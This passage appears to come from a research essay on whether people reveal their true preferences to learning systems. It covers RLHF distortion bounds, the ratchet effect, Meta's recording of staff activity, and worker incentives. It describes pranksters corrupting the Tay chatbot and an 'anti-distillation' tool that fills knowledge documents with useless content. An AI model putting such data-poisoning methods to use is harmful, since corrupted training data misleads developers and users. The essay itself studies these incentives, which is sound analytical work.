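on some populations, even with unlimited data. (They write β for λ.) For λ = 5, this is about 2.5, whether there are three options or three million. It grows roughly like λ/2 as people become more reliable, because reliable choices show less about how much each option matters. At very low λ it approaches 1, though the system then needs an enormous number of comparisons to distinguish preferences from noise.

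One existing method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, reaches this limit. It is based on a game in which two players each name an option and receive the margin by which it beats the other player's option in people's comparisons. The method chooses options with the probabilities that an optimal player would use. Standard RLHF treats everyone's answers as if they came from a single person. Gölz and colleagues show that when λ is large, the distortion of standard RLHF can be at least about λ, which is twice the limit.

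The difference between Nash learning and RLHF becomes much greater when the trained model has to stay close to the original one, as developers usually require. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, measured against the best model that meets this requirement, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with λ. If the system's choices of the two options in each comparison are correlated, the distortion of RLHF can be arbitrarily large even for a fixed λ.

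These results assume that people answer according to the formula, using their true rewards. Someone who knows how the system works could answer as if they cared more than they do, as Dan did when he almost stopped making mistakes. This kind of exaggeration doesn't affect harmonic scoring because it uses only the order of people's preferences.

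## Whether real work meets the condition

The honesty results in Fickinger and colleagues' paper require a large work weight β, and few real jobs seem to provide one. If an hour of a person's own work matters as much to them as an hour of the robot's, one month of demonstration before ten years of robot work gives β = 1/120. The paper's bounds can require a β above 20, which would mean more than ten years of observed work for every six months of robot work.

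One objection is that the general condition, βΔ > G, holds only if everything the robot could do for someone matters less to them than the loss from doing their own work in the second-best way. The guarantee is therefore weaker when the robot's help matters more to the person.

### How far the objection reaches

The condition covers every possible robot, and most robots, like the one that took a vote between three cooks, give people fewer chances to lie. But the work itself has little to do with this. At β = 1/120, 32.8 per cent of people might still lie in that vote, compared with 33.3 per cent for a staged demonstration.

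A better reply is that one person may have little influence. When a robot averages the work of N people and each person's loss is proportional to the distance from what they want, people are honest once β exceeds 1/N. If more than 120 people share the robot, one month of work before ten years of robot work is then enough. This could apply to a system that learns from a whole company, but not to one that serves a family of four. The reply also fails if people act together. If 50 people out of 1,000 agree to water one extra flower bed each, the average moves by 0.05 beds instead of 0.001, so the agreement benefits each of them whenever β is below 0.05. Such agreements are hard to keep, however, because each person would do better by leaving the extra watering to the other 49.

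People also discount the future, but ordinary impatience changes β little. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the ten years of robot work count for about 77 months, so β rises from 1/120 to 1/77. If the robot works indefinitely, β reaches 1 only if a person values each month half as much as the one before. A temporary worker who will leave a month after the robot takes over, and does not care what happens after leaving, has a β of 1 after one month of observed work. Such workers have more reason to be honest, but the robot will spend most of its time serving other people.

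Finally, the person may go on working alongside the robot. This does not raise β if the robot learned everything in the first month, because the later work is worth the same to the person whatever they demonstrated. It can raise β if the robot keeps learning and forgets what it learned from earlier work. If the robot relearns each month from the latest month of work, and then does as much work as the person, β is 1 however many years the arrangement lasts. If the person does three times as much work as the robot, β is 3, and the share who might lie in the cooks' vote falls to under 5 per cent. However, the robot then never has more than a month of data to learn from.

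### Tay and the work account

Fickinger and colleagues identify three problems with Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that pranksters corrupted. Tay's users knew they were dealing with a system they could manipulate. They mostly wanted entertainment, whereas its creators wanted it to imitate a normal person. The pranksters also had different goals from other users, which they pursued by posting extreme messages in large numbers. Fickinger and colleagues suggest learning from people's work accounts instead, which relies on posts there having consequences.

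Suppose Iris values a civil post at 1 and an offensive one at 0, and Jonas has the opposite tastes. On anonymous accounts, each posts what they like. On work accounts, the employer imposes a penalty of 5 for an offensive post. Jonas then gets 0 from a civil post and −4 from an offensive one, so he posts civilly, as Iris does. The chatbot behaves better, but it has learned nothing about how Jonas and Iris differ.

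Without the penalty, a larger β would have made the problem worse. If Jonas enjoys writing offensive posts, his enjoyment is part of the direct reward from his demonstration, and he writes more of them the more weight he gives that reward. Some of Tay's pranksters may have been honestly showing what they enjoyed. An employer's penalty makes people conform, but the collegial argument needs the penalty to come from their own preferences, as in Ana's garden. Conformity may be enough for a company that wants its chatbot to sound like a normal person, but it doesn't help a robot that has to weigh Iris's wishes against Jonas's.

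*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) gives experimental evidence that being watched changes paid work in this way. Workers relied less on AI recommendations when an evaluator could see how much they used them. They could have made up for this by taking more care over their initial choices, but those were no more accurate than before, and their performance fell. That loss was not enough to stop them from changing their behaviour. A system that learned from the observed sessions would underestimate how much the workers trusted the AI.

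### What economists know about costly lies

The collegial condition belongs to a wider theory of what happens when lying carries a penalty. Partial verification, in which people cannot get away with some lies, goes back to Green and Laffont (1986). In later models, any lie is possible, but some carry larger penalties than others. The designer usually knows what penalty each kind of person would face for each lie. A robot that watches real work doesn't have this information, because the penalties depend on the preferences it is trying to learn.

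A robot can sometimes learn the truth even if nobody demonstrates honestly. Take again the two people who share a robot and ten flower beds. The first waters 2 beds, and the second wants 6 and loses the square of any distance from that. At β = 1, if the robot takes the second person's work at face value, they water 6.8 beds. Suppose the robot instead assumes that this person stretches their distance from the first person's 2 by a factor *a*, and corrects for it. The person's best choice is then to stretch by exactly *a* if

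4βa(a − 1) = 1.

At β = 1, this gives a = 1.21. The person again waters about 6.8 beds, but the robot correctly infers that they want 6. If someone wants 5, they water about 5.6, and the robot correctly infers 5.

With a small β, the same code needs more beds than there are. At β = 1/120, *a* is 6, so a person who wants 6 beds would have to water 26. Only ten exist, so people with quite different wishes all water ten and the robot cannot tell them apart. Kartik found a similar pattern in a 2009 model of communication with lying costs. In the model, people exaggerate and a listener who expects it can often work out the truth, but those near the top of the scale all make the same extreme claim.

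When lying involves a loss, this also weakens the *revelation principle*, which holds that whatever a designer can achieve with some mechanism, they can achieve with one in which honesty is everyone's best choice. Kephart and Conitzer worked out in 2016 when the principle still holds in such cases. To see how it can fail, suppose a warehouse robot should help only people with bad backs, and its help is worth 3 to anyone. People with bad backs move boxes on a trolley, and everyone else carries them up the stairs. A healthy person who uses a trolley loses 2 by working more slowly, so if the robot helps all trolley users, they gain 1 by pretending.

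Now suppose the robot helps only people who push a trolley up a long ramp. Doing so lowers the utility of someone with a bad back by 1 and that of a healthy person by 4. Only people with bad backs take the ramp, so the robot helps exactly the right people, although they work in a way they would not otherwise choose. No rule could sort people this well if everyone worked as they normally would. Requiring honest work can therefore rule out useful mechanisms.

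### When good work raises the target

Employers have long watched paid work and used what they learned. A factory might pay a bonus for output above a target and then raise the target for workers who beat it. Workers who foresee this hold back, which economists call the *ratchet effect*. Weitzman analysed it in 1980. Suppose a worker earns a bonus *b* for each unit above the target, and the target then moves by a share *h* of the gap between output and target. One more unit this year raises next year's target by *h*, the following year's by h(1 − h), and so on. If the worker discounts later pay at a rate *r*, the extra unit is worth

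b − bh/(r + h) = b · r/(r + h).

With h = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the worker has only a sixth of the incentive that the bonus seems to offer. A worker who will leave before the next target is set has the full incentive. As with β, the result depends on how much today's pay counts relative to the later use of today's performance.

Much of the difficulty arises because employers cannot promise not to use what they learn. In a 1985 model by Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, an efficient producer may imitate an inefficient one to avoid harder targets later. Competition for workers can reduce this problem, because a person with other offers has less to fear from what one employer learns. In a laboratory experiment published in 2011, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval saw workers hold back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, and hardly at all once there was, whether conditions favoured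 firms or workers.

Strategic buyers face a similar choice in repeated auctions. Suppose a buyer values an advertising slot at 10 and the seller asks for 8. If the buyer accepts, the price stays at 8 and the buyer gains 2 every round. If the buyer refuses, they get nothing now, but the seller concludes the slot is worth less to them and charges 5 from then on. Refusing loses 2 in the first round and gains an extra 3 in each later one, the same numbers as in Ana's garden. If a reward in the next round is worth δ times a reward now, the later rounds together count δ/(1 − δ) times as much as the first, so β = (1 − δ)/δ. The buyer is honest if β exceeds 1.5, which means δ is below 0.4.

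In 2013, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed proved that such impatience is essential. If buyers discount the future, a seller can learn what to charge, and its average loss per round, compared with facing an honest buyer, shrinks to zero. Otherwise, the total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds under every pricing method. The seller's advantage is being more patient than the buyer, but a robot that serves a household for ten years has no such advantage over the people who live there.

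In both literatures, people hide how productive they are or how much they would pay, because the employer or seller would use the truth against them. A person in an assistance game, however, normally wants the robot to learn about them. The recent cases of recorded office work are closer to the ratchet effect than to an assistance game.

### Recording office work to train AI

In April 2026, Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots, according to *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI* (Roytburg, 2026). Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) reports that the company wanted to build AI agents that can carry out work tasks by themselves. TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees’ keystrokes and screenshots to train AI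 agents* quotes a memo telling employees that they could help the models "simply by doing their daily work", which is close to the learning phase in the 2020 papers. News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training* reports that Meta also said it would use the data only to train models, not to assess performance. If employees believed this, they had less reason to work differently to impress their managers.

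*Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Mathur, 2026) reports that employees could not opt out of the programme at first and that more than 1,800 signed a petition to scrap it. They worried about passwords and credit card details, and some feared that the data would help to replace them. In June, Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Later that month it halted the programme after a failure that, according to *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026), let the whole company see sensitive data. By mid-September the programme was still suspended, and Meta had not said whether it had trained any models on the recordings.

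The employees' fear of being replaced was reasonable. TechRadar noted that the recording began shortly before Meta was due to lay off about 10 per cent of its workforce. In August, Shanklin (2026) wrote in *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* that the company had dropped a plan to lay off thousands more because its AI was not good enough. The objective with β is a poor fit for employees who expect to lose their jobs to the system, because they would rather it learned nothing.

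Mathur describes a petition and demands to end the programme, but does not mention anyone working differently to spoil the data. We would expect this if each employee had little influence on the model. One person's misleading clicks would hardly affect a model trained on a whole workforce, while a petition could stop the recording.

The closest thing to strategic distortion comes from China. Caixin Global's *When employees leave, their AI clones carry on working* (2026) describes a tool called "colleague.skill" that went viral as companies pushed to capture what their employees know. Within a week, somebody had released "anti-distillation.skill", which rewrites an employee's knowledge documents, replacing the important parts with "correct but useless nonsense" while the employee keeps the real expertise. It attracted more than 4 million views. The view count doesn't measure how many people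 used it on their employers, but the choice of target fits the theory, because a document that explains a job to a machine is a staged demonstration, and employees can spoil it without doing the job itself any worse.

Survey evidence points the same way. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, showed 1,039 US workers one of two short videos about what AI can do at work. Only one explained that companies can train AI on records of people's work. Workers who saw that version scored 35 per cent higher on an index of unwillingness to share what they know, for example by documenting their work or recording a demonstration. They also scored 19 per cent higher on an index of working more slowly and avoiding monitored systems, but that difference was not statistically significant.

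Most of these answers are statements of intent. Cullen and colleagues also asked participants for real permission to train an AI on the answers they had just given, which mattered to them because they earn money from surveys. The video reduced agreement by only about 3 per cent, a marginally significant effect. People may be more willing to say they would withhold knowledge than to do it, although giving permission for one survey also risks much less than teaching a machine one's main job.

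*Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) points out that workers who withhold their knowledge may have to give up a tool, because the assistants that record people's work are often the tools they do it with. It cites a rollout to more than 5,000 customer support workers, in which an assistant trained on successful colleagues' conversations raised productivity by 15 per cent on average. Novices and less skilled workers gained most, so the experts, whose knowledge the company most wants to capture, would probably lose least by working without the assistant.

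An employer can avoid distortion by using work that people did before they knew anyone would learn from it. OpenAI was reported in January to be asking contractors to upload presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs, according to News Ghana. Nobody could have made those files to mislead a future AI system, but the contractors still choose which ones to upload. The supply of such work is also limited, because people who know that companies collect old work may start to work with that in mind.

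### Paying people to cooperate

Workers can withhold information in some ways without losing anything, and no value of β can then protect the robot. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) models this case. A worker can shirk, cooperate with the training of an AI system, or *obstruct* it by working normally while leaving the system little to learn from. For example, the worker might serve customers through unrecorded channels or leave exceptions unlabelled. The paper cites a 2026 survey in which 91 per cent of full-time US workers named at least one thing they could do to limit the data their employer records. The most common answers were ordinary choices about how to communicate and document work, which need not reduce output.

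Suppose effort costs the worker 10 a month, the firm catches and dismisses shirkers at a rate of 0.25 a month, and unemployment is worth nothing. Without AI, the worker makes an effort only if the job is worth at least 40 to them, because 0.25 × 40 = 10. Now let cooperation finish the training, and so end the job, at a rate of 0.1 a month. A shirker teaches the system nothing and avoids that risk. The job must therefore be worth at least

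10 / (0.25 − 0.1) = 67.

The worker is better off than without AI, even though the system will replace them. Faster training makes this more expensive for the firm. At a rate of 0.2, the job has to be worth 200. The worker will also obstruct if training would end the job at a higher rate than the firm catches obstruction. A firm that pays only wages may therefore train its system more slowly than it could, or hire no one to train it, as Gans and Landry show.

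A bonus on completion solves both problems in the model. If the firm pays 40 when the training is finished, the worker loses nothing when the job ends, so a job worth 40 is again enough and the worker has no reason to obstruct the training. But the worker has to trust the firm to pay, and once the system works, the firm gains by denying that a particular worker's cooperation completed it.

Cullen and colleagues consider payment for the data itself. If each worker owns the records of their own work and can refuse to let the firm use them, nobody in their model has a reason to withhold knowledge. But workers may still earn little from the records, because if ten people's records are interchangeable, the firm needs only one set and can ignore any single refusal. In the extreme case, the workers get none of the gains from AI. If workers own the records collectively, refusing would leave the firm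 with no records to use. Both sides are then better off in the model than without AI, though the model leaves out disagreements among the workers.

These payments can get workers to demonstrate a skill well, but they do not make it easier to find out what people want, because a worker who earns a bonus for training a system will demonstrate whatever completes the training.

### Checking what people say they want

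Where money is unsuitable, a designer can use audits. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, study a planner who gives an item to one of several people in each round, based on how much they say it is worth to them. The planner can pay for an audit that reveals the winner's true value, but only after handing over the item. The planner cannot take the item back or impose a fine, but can treat people less favourably in later rounds.

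Auditing every winner with the same fixed probability gives a poor trade-off because lowering losses requires proportionally more audits. Dai and colleagues instead adapt the audits to what has happened so far and let people object when the planner's estimates about them look wrong. With K people and T rounds, total lost welfare then stays below a limit proportional to K², however many rounds there are, and the expected number of audits grows at most in proportion to K³ log T. Going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles the limit on audits, but going from five people to ten multiplies it by eight.

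A robot that divides its time among several people could use a similar scheme if there is some way to find out how much its help was worth to them. Dai and colleagues suggest surveys and records of use, and extend their results to audits that are noisy or that people can partly distort. Records would show whether Cara used the robot's help, but would be only weak evidence of whether it was worth 0.4 or 0.1 to her. She could give her own estimate in a survey, but she would again lose nothing by exaggerating.
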